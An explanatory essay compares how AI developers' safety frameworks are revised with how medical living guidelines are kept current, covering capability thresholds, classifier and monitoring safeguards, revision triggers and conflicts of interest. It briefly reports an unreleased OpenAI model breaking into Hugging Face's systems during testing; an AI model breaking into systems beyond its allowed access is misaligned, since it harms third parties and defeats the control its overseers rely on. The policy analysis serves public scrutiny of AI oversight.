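# How AI developers' safety frameworks are revised, and how they should be

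## Safety frameworks, living guidelines and the need to revise both

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) sets out which model abilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write such documents, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with a published framework.

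Frameworks mostly cover a few very large harms, most commonly help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research at the level of human experts. Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily, but California law now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Anthropic and OpenAI deal with their legal duties in separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

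AI companies often revise their safety frameworks, sometimes because the evidence has changed and sometimes because a promise has become hard to keep. Outsiders can find it difficult to tell which reason applies.

### A threshold and its safeguards

Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability, and the safeguards that the developer must apply to any model that reaches them. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, such a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

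The threshold concerns help given to someone with something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, so a model that is useful only to professional virologists does not count. The help must extend to obtaining and deploying a weapon, which is much more than explaining how one works. The word "significantly" has no number attached. The word "non-novel" separates this threshold from one for new kinds of weapon, which concerns help given to a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The wording has already changed since the 2025 text that METR quotes, in which the threshold was called CBRN-3, also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and had no clause about catastrophic damage.

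The developer runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials (which measure how much a model helps novices with a task), tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Developers can't test the threshold directly by giving a student the model and waiting to see whether they build a weapon, so someone has to judge what the test scores imply about the real risk. Careless testing also makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

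The safeguards that go with this threshold are called ASL-3. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and a higher number means stronger protection. Anthropic originally used the term for both models and protections, but since October 2024 has used it only for protections. ASL-3 includes deployment safeguards, which limit what users can get out of the model, and security safeguards, which protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Security matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters.

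In October 2024 Anthropic planned the deployment side in four layers:

- Access controls fit the protections to the user, so that a vetted research partner can get exemptions that the public cannot.
- Classifiers, which are AI models trained to spot dangerous content, read prompts and answers in real time and can step in while an answer is still forming.
- Slower monitoring goes over conversations afterwards. A cheap model scans everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to a stronger one.
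- A rapid-response team patches newly found jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's restrictions.

Anthropic planned to require several people to authorize access to its model weights and to put a time limit on that access. It also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

Anthropic described those plans as non-binding. The current policy is less detailed but sets more of a minimum. Anthropic undertakes to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first generation of "Constitutional Classifiers", along with access controls, bug bounties and security measures, though it warns that the specifics may change. For more capable future models, it has stopped listing controls in advance because it found such lists "overly rigid", and instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. A standard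 such as "make a strong argument" hardly goes out of date, whereas a list of controls quickly does, but an outsider can check the list item by item, and the standard leaves far more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

### The if-then design

The original frameworks linked thresholds to safeguards through a conditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarized it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. For example, if Anthropic tests a new model and finds that it has reached the weapons threshold, ASL-3 protections must be in place. If they are not ready, Anthropic must hold the model back until they are, and in the worst case stop training it.

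This design is attractive because nobody has to predict when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects AI to help build weapons next year and someone who thinks it never will can both sign the same promise, since it requires nothing until the condition is met. The promise also gives engineers a deadline, and Anthropic still counts the resulting pressure, which it calls a "forcing function", among the successes of its policy.

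The promise means little unless testing stays ahead of the danger, so Anthropic's first version set a testing schedule and a safety buffer. Both were based on effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic was to test again after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. The tests were also meant to establish that models were at least a sixfold increase below the danger threshold. If a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute passed with that buffer intact, the threshold would lie somewhere beyond 6 units, and the next test would be due by 4. This scheme depended on tests that could measure how far away a threshold was. Anthropic found that its tests could not do this, and it dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

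OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the same logic with two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company does nothing to reduce that risk.

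OpenAI has since had to act on the stricter of its two conditions. In August 2026 it found that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the finding, and Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

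Not every framework includes the "or stop" half of the promise. In METR's count of December 2025, all twelve frameworks had provisions for their own revision, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development. Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of the promise in February 2026, but it still paused the general release of new advanced models that November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

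### The versions so far

The table gives the published versions of the three frameworks. For Anthropic, the dates are when each version took effect. For Google DeepMind and OpenAI, they are the dates on the documents. OpenAI's versions run from the "Beta" (OpenAI, 2023) to Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025).

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | v1.0 (Sept 19) | Beta (Dec 18) | |
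| 2024 | v2.0 (Oct 15) | | v1.0 (May 17) |
| 2025 | v2.1 (Mar 31), v2.2 (May 14) | Version 2 (Apr 15) | v2.0 (Feb 4), v3.0 (Sept 22) |
| 2026 | v3.0 (Feb 24), v3.1 (Apr 2), v3.2 (Apr 29), v3.3 (May 26), v3.4 (July 8) | | v3.1 (Apr 17) |

Anthropic took almost thirteen months to produce the second version of its safety framework, and later published five versions in less than five months of 2026. OpenAI's framework is nearly twenty months old. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but had not published a replacement by early December. The number of versions is a poor measure of how much changed. Anthropic's v2.2 amended a footnote, while its v3.0 rewrote the whole policy.

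Anthropic and OpenAI each call their safety framework a "living document", meaning that they expect to change it as they learn. In medicine, the word "living" implies more specific duties.

### What "living" means in medicine

A systematic review is a structured attempt to find and weigh every study on one question, such as whether a certain drug prevents deaths from a certain disease. Before they start, the reviewers decide where they will search, which studies will count, and how they will judge each study's quality. Fixing these rules first makes it hard to pick only the studies that support a favored answer. The reviewers then collect every study that meets the rules and, where the studies are similar enough, pool their results. The weakness is that the search ends on a particular day, so the review will not include a large trial published a week later.

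A living systematic review uses the same method as an ordinary systematic review but repeats the search. The reviewers state an interval in advance, perhaps a month, search again at each interval, and update the review when they find a study that matters. Even when the conclusion stays the same, readers know that somebody checked recently and found no reason to change it. Without a record of such checks, readers can't tell whether an old document is unchanged because it is still right or because nobody has checked it.

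A guideline goes further than a review by telling doctors what to do. A panel weighs the evidence on benefits and harms and issues recommendations, often dozens in one document. In a living guideline, the panel can update each recommendation separately, as soon as relevant new evidence is available. If a trial overturns the advice on one drug, the panel rewrites only that recommendation. The panel relies on living reviews and on rules about how much new evidence justifies a change.

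Medicine began adopting living guidelines because conventional ones often lag behind the research. Doctors who follow an old guideline may keep prescribing a treatment that later trials have discredited, or fail to offer one that works. Revising a whole guideline is slow, so an urgent correction to one recommendation can be held up by the review of dozens that need no change. But constantly searching for new research takes a lot of work, and is worthwhile mainly where research is moving fast and a new result could plausibly change the advice.

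Medicine's procedures for revising guidelines were built mainly to keep advice from going out of date. Safety frameworks need such procedures too, because AI research moves fast, but they also need safeguards against the developer's conflict of interest. A guideline panel usually writes rules for other people, about treatments that other people sell. An AI developer writes the rules for itself, runs most of the tests, holds most of the evidence, and loses money when a threshold delays a product.

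### Two failures

A framework can fail when new evidence makes its text out of date. This happened to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the first signs that Astra might be at the Critical level appeared soon afterwards. OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of that framework dated from 2023.

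The threshold had worked reasonably well, since OpenAI could recognize that Astra might meet it, but the protections around models in training had fallen behind. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. It spent the following weeks writing stricter rules for isolating and monitoring its models, while it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

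The other failure is a developer weakening a commitment without telling anyone outside the company, or without a good reason. Weakening a commitment can be justified, because some early requirements turn out to be pointless, and keeping them wastes the time of the people who are supposed to be looking for real dangers.

That second question can be hard to settle even when a company is open about what it did. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the deadline to six months in the next version of its policy. It disclosed the delay and explained that the short interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That reason is plausible, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient could have made the same change, so readers can't tell from the revised text alone why the deadline was extended.

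Rules that stop a developer from weakening its safety framework can also delay needed corrections. Suppose a developer restricts access to any model that scores above 60 percent on a written virology exam. To reassure critics, it promises not to change the exam or the pass mark without a year of public consultation. Two months later, a laboratory study shows that exam scores barely predict whether a model can help a novice with laboratory work. One of the developer's models scores only 50 percent but is excellent at coaching novices in the laboratory. The developer knows this, but until it has consulted for a full year, its framework still allows the model to be released without restrictions.

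The developer is embarrassed, so it scraps the consultation and allows its head of safety to replace a test on the day new evidence appears. A week before launch, the next flagship model scores 64 percent on the exam. The head of safety finds a preprint arguing that the exam is too easy and replaces it with a harder one, on which the model scores 55 percent. The model launches on schedule, without anyone having broken a rule.

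The slow rule blocked an improvement, and the fast rule allowed safeguards to be weakened. Yet the two changes look alike on paper, because each replaces a flawed test in response to new research. The laboratory study would have been a reason to change the test whichever models the test caught, but the search for a harder exam began only after a model had failed the old one.

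## How a living guideline is kept up to date

The people who run living guidelines try to settle as much as they can before new results come in, because a panel that changes its rules after seeing an awkward result will look suspicious. A review team finds and summarizes the research, and a panel of clinicians, patients and experts in research methods then decides what to recommend. Much of the practical advice on running living guidelines comes from the Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022), which draws on the group's guidelines for stroke, diabetes, kidney disease, arthritis and COVID-19.

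### Why panels update one recommendation at a time

Most organizations update a whole guideline at fixed intervals, such as every three years. *Living systematic reviews* (Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that updating more often brings corrections sooner but wastes more work on recommendations that need no change.

Akl and colleagues cite a study of Spanish national guidelines in which a fifth of recommendations were out of date three years after publication. At that rate, a guideline with 40 recommendations would have about eight out of date after three years. A team that redid the whole guideline every year, with one review per recommendation, would carry out 120 reviews over that period to catch those eight.

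Akl and colleagues proposed making the single recommendation the "unit of update", so that a panel can review fast-moving recommendations often and leave stable ones alone. The GRADE Working Group (2020), which develops medicine's main system for grading evidence, described this as a way to keep advice current without making the work unmanageable.

Recommendations can depend on each other, which complicates updating them. If a guideline recommends a treatment for patients who test positive, and the panel then stops recommending the test, the treatment advice no longer makes sense. Akl and colleagues propose making both recommendations living, so that the panel updates them together.

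### Choosing the questions

To decide which questions deserve continual updating, the Australian consortium applies three criteria, and a question has to meet all of them:

- The answer matters a great deal to the people making decisions.
- The existing evidence is uncertain.
- New evidence is appearing or on its way, which the team can check by looking at registers of ongoing trials.

Whether the polio vaccine works is an important question, but the evidence is so strong that another trial would hardly change the advice. The best treatment for a rare disease may be very uncertain, but repeated searches will find nothing new if nobody is running trials. COVID-19 treatments met all three criteria in 2020 because the question was important, the evidence was uncertain, and new trials were under way.

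Questions that don't qualify for living updates can be reviewed less often. In *Updating* (2024), Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council suggests a review every five to ten years where the evidence is settled, every three to five years where it is building up, and at least yearly where researchers are publishing quickly and the answer is still uncertain.

### From the protocol to the evidence summary

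The review team writes its rules in a protocol, which also defines the patients, the treatment, what the treatment is compared with, and the outcomes of interest, such as deaths or hospital admissions. The team usually posts the protocol on a public register before starting, so anyone can later compare what it did with what it planned.

Living reviews put some strain on this safeguard because they last so long. A new class of drugs may appear, or enough randomized trials may accumulate for the team to stop using weaker studies. The consortium lets teams change their criteria for such reasons but warns that doing so without bias is difficult, since by then the team knows many of the results. It asks teams to report each change to the search and the version in which they made it.

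The consortium's standard is to search for new studies at least every three months. At the height of the pandemic, its COVID-19 team searched daily. Ideally, two people independently check which papers meet the criteria. The team then extracts the data and judges each study's risk of bias, for example whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Small teams can take some shortcuts, such as having the second person check only the rejected papers, but the consortium does not want them to skip or substantially change the assessment of bias. Finally, the team combines the results of similar studies in a weighted average, called a meta-analysis.

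Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, are often the fastest source of important results, but there is no clear process for retracting them. The Australian COVID-19 team planned to email researchers whose preprints were still unpublished after two months, but gave up because the researchers did not reply.

### What reopens a recommendation

The simplest policy is to bring every new study to the panel immediately. This is expensive, and often the study makes no difference, so many panels agree on triggers instead. The consortium describes several that a team can check against numbers:

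- **Size:** the new studies have reached a set number of participants or events.
- **Precision:** the new studies would narrow the range of plausible effects enough to matter for the decision.
- **Certainty:** the new evidence would change how confident the panel can be, for example from low to moderate.
- **Effect:** the combined result has reached a size that the panel agreed would matter, such as 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

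Suppose a panel decides that a drug is worth recommending if it prevents at least 20 deaths per 1,000 patients. The trials so far suggest that it prevents 25, with a plausible range of 8 to 42, so the real benefit could easily be too small. A large new trial moves the estimate to 27 and narrows the range to between 21 and 33. The whole range is now above 20, so the panel meets to reconsider. If the new trial had only narrowed the range to between 10 and 40, the panel would not have met, because the benefit could still have been too small. The team would still have reported finding the trial and put it in a backlog with a date for dealing with it.

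The consortium wants everyone to agree on the trigger beforehand, for the same reason that reviewers set their search rules before they search. A trigger only requires the panel to review its advice, and the panel may well keep it.

Panels also respond to events other than new studies. *Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues) lists the triggers used by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England. These triggers include a substantial change in policy or law, a safety warning about a drug, and data showing that a disease has become much more or less dangerous. NHMRC adds changes in how much people value an outcome, and the passage of time. Panels may also reconsider a recommendation when a price falls, for instance because a drug's patent has ended.

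Nobody has found the right level for these triggers. Akl and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, a panel may react to a chance finding and lose trust when it has to reverse itself. Chance findings become more likely the more often a team repeats its analysis. A very high threshold defeats the purpose of a living guideline. In practice, panels keep some discretion. The consortium lets them hold back minor studies when a major trial is about to report, and suggests that leaving out a famous trial could damage a guideline's credibility. For its COVID-19 guideline, the World Health Organization (WHO) used a much looser test than a numerical trigger, relying on a steering committee that weighed how much evidence there was and whether more was coming.

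### How GRADE rates certainty

Most panels use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, because the same trials might provide clear evidence on hospital admissions but almost none on deaths.

Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

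- The studies have flaws that could bias the results.
- The studies disagree with each other.
- The patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- There are too few data to pin down the size of the effect.
- Researchers have probably left unfavorable results unpublished.

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when an effect is very large or grows with the dose.

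The WHO's advice on corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, shows how this works. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Rochwerg, Agoritsas et al., 2020) estimated that the drugs prevented 87 deaths per 1,000 critically ill patients, with a range of 41 to 124, and rated this evidence as moderate. For patients with non-severe illness, the best estimate was 39 extra deaths per 1,000, but the range ran from 12 fewer deaths, a small benefit, to 107 more, a serious harm. The panel downgraded this evidence to low because the range was so wide and the trial had not concealed who was receiving the drug.

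Panels show these ratings in their wording. They write that a drug "reduces" deaths when certainty is high, "probably reduces" them when it is moderate, and "may reduce" them when it is low.

### From evidence to a recommendation

A recommendation for or against a treatment can be strong or conditional (some panels say "weak"). A panel makes a strong recommendation when it believes almost all well-informed patients would make the same choice, and a conditional one when it thinks most would but an appreciable minority would not.

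Besides certainty, the panel considers the size of the benefits and harms, what patients value, the cost, whether the treatment is practical to give, and whether recommending it would widen inequalities. So a panel can be fairly sure that a drug works and still advise against it.

Strong recommendations can also rest on very weak evidence. In 2023 the WHO panel considered VV116, an antiviral drug that had been tested in only one trial. None of the 771 patients died, so the trial could not show whether the drug saved lives. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and made a strong recommendation against using VV116 outside clinical trials, because it thought almost nobody would otherwise want a drug with such uncertain effects.

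The WHO panel tried to reach consensus but agreed on voting rules before its discussions started. A simple majority would decide whether a recommendation was for or against, and a strong recommendation needed 80 percent. The panel on the antiviral drug remdesivir had 28 members, so if everyone voted, 15 votes could decide the direction but a strong recommendation needed 23. The panel on corticosteroids did have to vote on its main recommendation.

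The panel also required different kinds of evidence for recommending a treatment and for reversing a recommendation. It had recommended sotrovimab, an antibody treatment, based on clinical trials. Laboratory tests later showed that the antibody worked poorly against newer variants of the virus, and the panel accepted those tests as enough to reverse its advice. It added that good laboratory results would never be enough to recommend an antibody, because a drug can work in a dish and still fail in patients.

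### Publication and the end of living mode

Some panels publish as soon as they and perhaps one overseeing organization have approved the change. Others hold a public consultation first, which takes longer but gives outsiders a chance to object. NHMRC expects consultation on any change to a recommendation's wording, strength or direction. It lets developers make small editorial corrections as "maintenance" if they log them, but not changes to recommendations.

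The consortium suggests numbering guideline versions like software releases. A new recommendation, or a change in the strength or direction of an old one, gets a new whole number, and an updated search that doesn't change the advice gets a decimal. NHMRC also wants each recommendation to show when somebody last reviewed the evidence, whether they found anything, and when the next review is due. Akl and colleagues propose keeping old versions available, together with the evidence tables and the names and declared interests of the panel members who wrote them.

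When a question stops meeting one of the three criteria, the panel can move it back to an ordinary schedule. The panel may also have to do this if the money runs out. By the consortium's standard, a guideline is unlikely to count as living if its team has gone more than six months without searching for and reviewing new evidence. NHMRC withdraws its approval from any guideline, living or not, that nobody has reviewed within five years.

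### The WHO's advice on remdesivir

The antiviral remdesivir was one of the first drugs doctors tried against COVID-19. The WHO changed its advice on the drug several times in three years, mostly by making separate recommendations for smaller groups of patients.

| Date | Patients | WHO's advice |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | In hospital, any severity | Conditional, against |
| April 2022 | Non-severe illness, highest risk of hospitalization | Conditional, for |
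| September 2022 | Severe illness | Conditional, for |
| September 2022 | Critical illness | Conditional, against |
| November 2023 | Non-severe, high risk | Conditional, for (unchanged) |
| November 2023 | Non-severe, moderate risk | Conditional, against |
| November 2023 | Non-severe, low risk | Strong, against |

SOLIDARITY, a large international trial organized by the WHO, prompted the 2020 recommendation. The researchers posted their results as a preprint on October 15, 2020, and the panel published its advice 36 days later. The panel drew on four trials with 7,333 patients, about three quarters of them from SOLIDARITY. The evidence was of low or very low certainty for every outcome, including deaths and the need for a ventilator.

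Rochwerg and colleagues found no good evidence that remdesivir helped, but stressed that they had not proved it useless. They thought that the burden of proof should fall on a new and expensive drug. They also saw signs that it might help patients who were not critically ill, but did not act on them because the researchers had not predicted which patients would benefit, there was little earlier evidence of such a difference, and the lines between the groups were fairly arbitrary. A team that divides its data in enough ways will usually find some group in which a useless drug seems to work. Rochwerg and colleagues asked for more trials instead.

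After more trials, *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2022) recommended remdesivir in April 2022 for patients with non-severe illness who were at the highest risk of ending up in hospital. A later version of the same document, *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), reports that the panel reconsidered severity that September and now found the difference between severe and critical patients credible enough to justify separate advice. Severe patients have low oxygen levels or signs of pneumonia, for example, while critical patients need life support such as a ventilator.

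If that difference is real, the panel's caution in 2020 led it to advise against remdesivir for 22 months, when the drug could have saved some severely ill patients. But the evidence that it improves their survival was still of low certainty in 2022, so the early signs could turn out to be due to chance.

The November 2023 version differs because the panel also changed its own standard. It had assumed that patients with non-severe illness would care about a drug if it cut their risk of hospitalization by 6 percentage points. It lowered this threshold to 1.5 points, or 15 fewer admissions per 1,000 patients. It also sorted patients into groups with a high (6 percent), moderate (3 percent) or low (0.5 percent) risk of hospitalization.

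These numbers largely determine which drugs can pass. Without treatment, 60 out of 1,000 high-risk patients would go to hospital, so a drug has to prevent a quarter of those admissions to reach the new threshold. For moderate-risk patients, it has to prevent half. Only 5 out of 1,000 low-risk patients would go to hospital, so even a drug that prevented every admission would fall short. Under the old threshold, a drug had to prevent every admission in the high-risk group.

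The panel set both the old and new figures without studies of what reduction patients considered important. It explained that hospitalization had become rarer, drugs easier to get, and doctors more confident that the drugs were safe. Those are sensible reasons for a lower threshold, but they do not explain why the panel chose 1.5 rather than 1 or 3. The panel did announce the new figure at the top of the document and admit that it was uncertain.

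Remdesivir probably passes the new test for moderate-risk patients, with moderate certainty. The panel advised against it anyway, because it requires three days of infusions and most of these patients could take nirmatrelvir/ritonavir (Paxlovid) pills instead.

### How long the recommendations last

McFarlane and colleagues followed each of the 1,182 recommendations in NICE's 26 COVID-19 guidelines from publication until NICE updated or withdrew it, or until the study ended in August 2022. NICE had updated or withdrawn half of them within 739 days of publication, or about two years. An earlier study of whole NICE guidelines had put their median lifespan at about five years.

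Some kinds of recommendation lasted much longer than others. Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, while those about other kinds of treatment, such as breathing support and rehabilitation, lasted 775. The median was 321 days for recommendations based on quantitative studies and 739 for those based on the committee's judgment. This supports updating recommendations separately, since a single schedule would have been too slow for the drugs or needlessly fast for nearly everything else.

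The study is less informative about whether the advice was right. A recommendation counted as current until NICE acted, so a wrong one would still have counted as current if nobody noticed the error, and a slower organization would have appeared to write longer-lasting advice. Committee judgments may have lasted longer partly because few studies could contradict them.

It is also unclear how often the advice really changed. McFarlane and colleagues counted 791 major updates and 163 minor ones, but "major" included withdrawing a recommendation, moving it to another guideline, and redoing an analysis without changing the wording. More than half of the recommendations concerned the organization of services, and NICE often withdrew these. Many of the major updates may therefore have been withdrawals of emergency advice from early in the pandemic.

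NICE took only 29 days on average to publish an update once it had decided to act. That excludes the time between a study appearing and NICE deciding that it mattered.

### Labor and lapses

Updating a guideline this quickly takes a lot of people. McFarlane and colleagues attribute the speed partly to a standing group of experts that NICE could call on when needed, and to the reuse of other organizations' data. Australia's COVID-19 guideline had nine panels covering different patients and types of care, plus a steering committee and a team of evidence reviewers. At the peak it needed daily searches and weekly panel meetings, and by 2022 it had reached version 57.

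Few teams can keep updating a guideline that often. As research slowed, the Australians kept daily searches only for their most important questions and searched weekly for the rest. The stroke guideline team still searched every month but began consulting its panels every six months instead of every two or three, unless a critical study appeared. Patient representatives on several of the guidelines found the unpredictable workload and short-notice meetings hard to manage.

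NHMRC notes that updates often wait for funding, even when everyone agrees that a guideline needs them. It asks guideline developers to record that an update is due even if they can't start one yet, so readers at least know the advice may be out of date.

Living reviews can fall behind too. The WHO's advice relied on a living meta-analysis, and by November 2023 the latest version in a journal was 17 months old. The panel had newer data because the researchers had posted results online and submitted a new paper, but a doctor who read only the journal would have seen the old results. Version 14 of the guideline was the last that *The BMJ* published. The abstract of *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020) refers readers to the WHO's website for later updates, which stops them from mistaking the final journal version for the current one.

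### Conflicts of interest

Panel members often have links to the companies whose drugs they judge. They may have received consulting fees or research grants, or built their careers on a particular treatment. Under the US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards, which the WHO panel followed, chairs should have no conflicts of interest, only a minority of members may have them, and funders should have no role in writing the guideline.

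The WHO required every panel member to fill in a disclosure form, and found no relevant conflicts of interest among the 28 people who judged remdesivir. Four of them were patients who had survived COVID-19. The WHO also separated the people who summarized the evidence from those who made the recommendation. The researchers who did the meta-analysis rated the certainty of their own findings, and the panel then rated it independently.

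Members of a living guideline panel may serve for years and take on new interests in that time, so declaring conflicts of interest only at the start is not enough. The consortium asks members to update their declarations regularly. Its arthritis group gives each participant a conflict score and reassesses it periodically, and its COVID-19 guideline had a committee to handle conflicts. The consortium admits that the best way to handle conflicts in living guidelines is still unsettled.

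Disclosure forms also have gaps, because they rely on people's honesty and cover individuals but not institutions. The WHO chose the panel on remdesivir and had also run the trial that supplied most of the evidence. There is no sign that this influenced the result, and the panel was willing to rate the evidence as low. Still, an organization has some stake in the importance of its own research, and a panel member's declaration of personal interests would not reveal that.

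Drug companies can also influence a panel through the data they choose to share. Australia's drug regulator sometimes gave the COVID-19 team confidential trial reports, with the company's permission. These contained far more detail than published papers and helped the team check for bias, but the team had trouble publishing the data behind its recommendations.

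## What starts a revision, and what happens when nothing does

Most triggers in AI developers' safety frameworks only require the developer to test a model or publish a report under the existing rules, whereas a trigger in a medical guideline starts a review of the advice itself. A developer can therefore run frequent tests for years without ever having to review its framework.

### The kinds of trigger

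The table sorts the main triggers that Anthropic and OpenAI have named. Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the two about computing power and upgraded safeguards.

| Kind of trigger | Wording or event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | OpenAI: "at least once a year" | Review the framework and "potentially" update it |
| Calendar date | Anthropic: "every 3-6 months" | Publish a Risk Report on its models |
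| Growth in computing power | Anthropic, in earlier versions: a fourfold rise in effective compute | Test its models again |
| Upgrade of safeguards | Anthropic, from March 2025: a move to a new set of required safeguards | Reconsider all its capability thresholds |
| Incident | OpenAI: "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected" | Check the evidence and review the safeguards |
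| New threat analysis | OpenAI: "when we learn significant new information" | Review and update the list of risks it tracks |
| Discretion | Anthropic: "as needed" | Nothing, until the employee in charge of the policy proposes a change |

Only the yearly review, the upgrade of safeguards and the new threat analysis concern the text of the policy. The threat analysis obliges OpenAI to do very little, since OpenAI decides whether new information is significant. The yearly review leaves less room for judgment because it depends on a date.

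OpenAI's framework is dated April 15, 2025, so its first yearly review was due by April 15, 2026. No new version appeared. That breaks no promise, because OpenAI may have reviewed the text and decided to keep it. But it never undertook to announce a review that changed nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether the review took place. (The law sets some review dates too, and OpenAI's separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has its own section on updates.)

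The triggers for testing are more demanding. OpenAI must test any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards don't address. This covers each frontier model it plans to release, and AI agents it uses only internally if they are a substantial advance. It also covers old models if, for example, OpenAI decides to release their weights or let customers fine-tune them. Because these triggers depend on what OpenAI does with a model, testing keeps pace with its releases and no one has to guess how often to test.

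Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on a regular schedule and additional analyses when certain events occur. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. A regular report can describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If nothing triggers an additional analysis and the reports come six months apart, a reader could be relying on information that is seven months old.

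Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's lists accidents as a reason for revision. OpenAI must review any safeguard that fails. If a risk develops suddenly, it "can request" a faster decision from its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel of leaders that advises on safeguards. Anthropic must investigate staff reports that it has broken its policy, and tell its board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. These measures are useful, but a company could take all of them after a serious accident without changing its framework. OpenAI did decide to rewrite its framework after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the framework didn't require it to.

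Anthropic has made most of its recent revisions at its own discretion. It published version 3.1 after readers pointed out two ambiguous passages, one of which left the meaning of "doubling the rate of progress" unclear. It published version 3.3 partly to make a weapons threshold match the danger Anthropic had in mind. This is a reasonable way to fix mistakes that everyone wants fixed, but it works less well when a correction would be expensive or when nobody notices that a passage is out of date.

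Anthropic must revise one of its documents, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, when it achieves a goal. The roadmap lists public safety goals, and the company has to set new ones when it achieves one. In April 2026 it reported that it had met its goal of launching a set of ambitious research projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. But success is the easiest kind of trigger to comply with, because the company has good news to announce.

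### From three months to six

Anthropic's original testing schedule had two conditions, a fourfold rise in effective compute and a three-month limit. The compute condition covers bigger training runs. Engineers can also make a model more capable afterwards with little extra training, by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, and the time limit covers those improvements.

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rise but replaced the three-month limit with "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". If such enhancements push a model over a threshold at a random moment between two tests, a developer that tests every three months will be unaware of it for a month and a half on average, and for three months at worst. Testing every six months doubles both delays.

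Anthropic's reason was that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest tests three days late.
- It had replaced the tasks it used to test whether models could work autonomously, without revising the policy, although one reading of the policy required a revision.
- Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.
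- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

It judged that none of these had made its models significantly less safe.

The third shortfall makes Anthropic's reason more believable. A team that forgets to let a model reason step by step during a test is probably rushing, and such a test can miss a dangerous ability altogether. Anthropic also said that the three extra days had produced better tests. Testing twice a year could well be safer than testing four times if the extra time makes each round more careful.

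Anthropic's remedy is harder to defend. It overran its three-month limit by three days, then extended the limit to six months. It doesn't explain in its changelog or on its page of updates why it chose six months rather than four, or why it couldn't hire more testers. It could also have run quick tests every three months and thorough ones every six. OpenAI adopted a similar division in 2025, with automated tests before every deployment and "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, when its advisers want more evidence.

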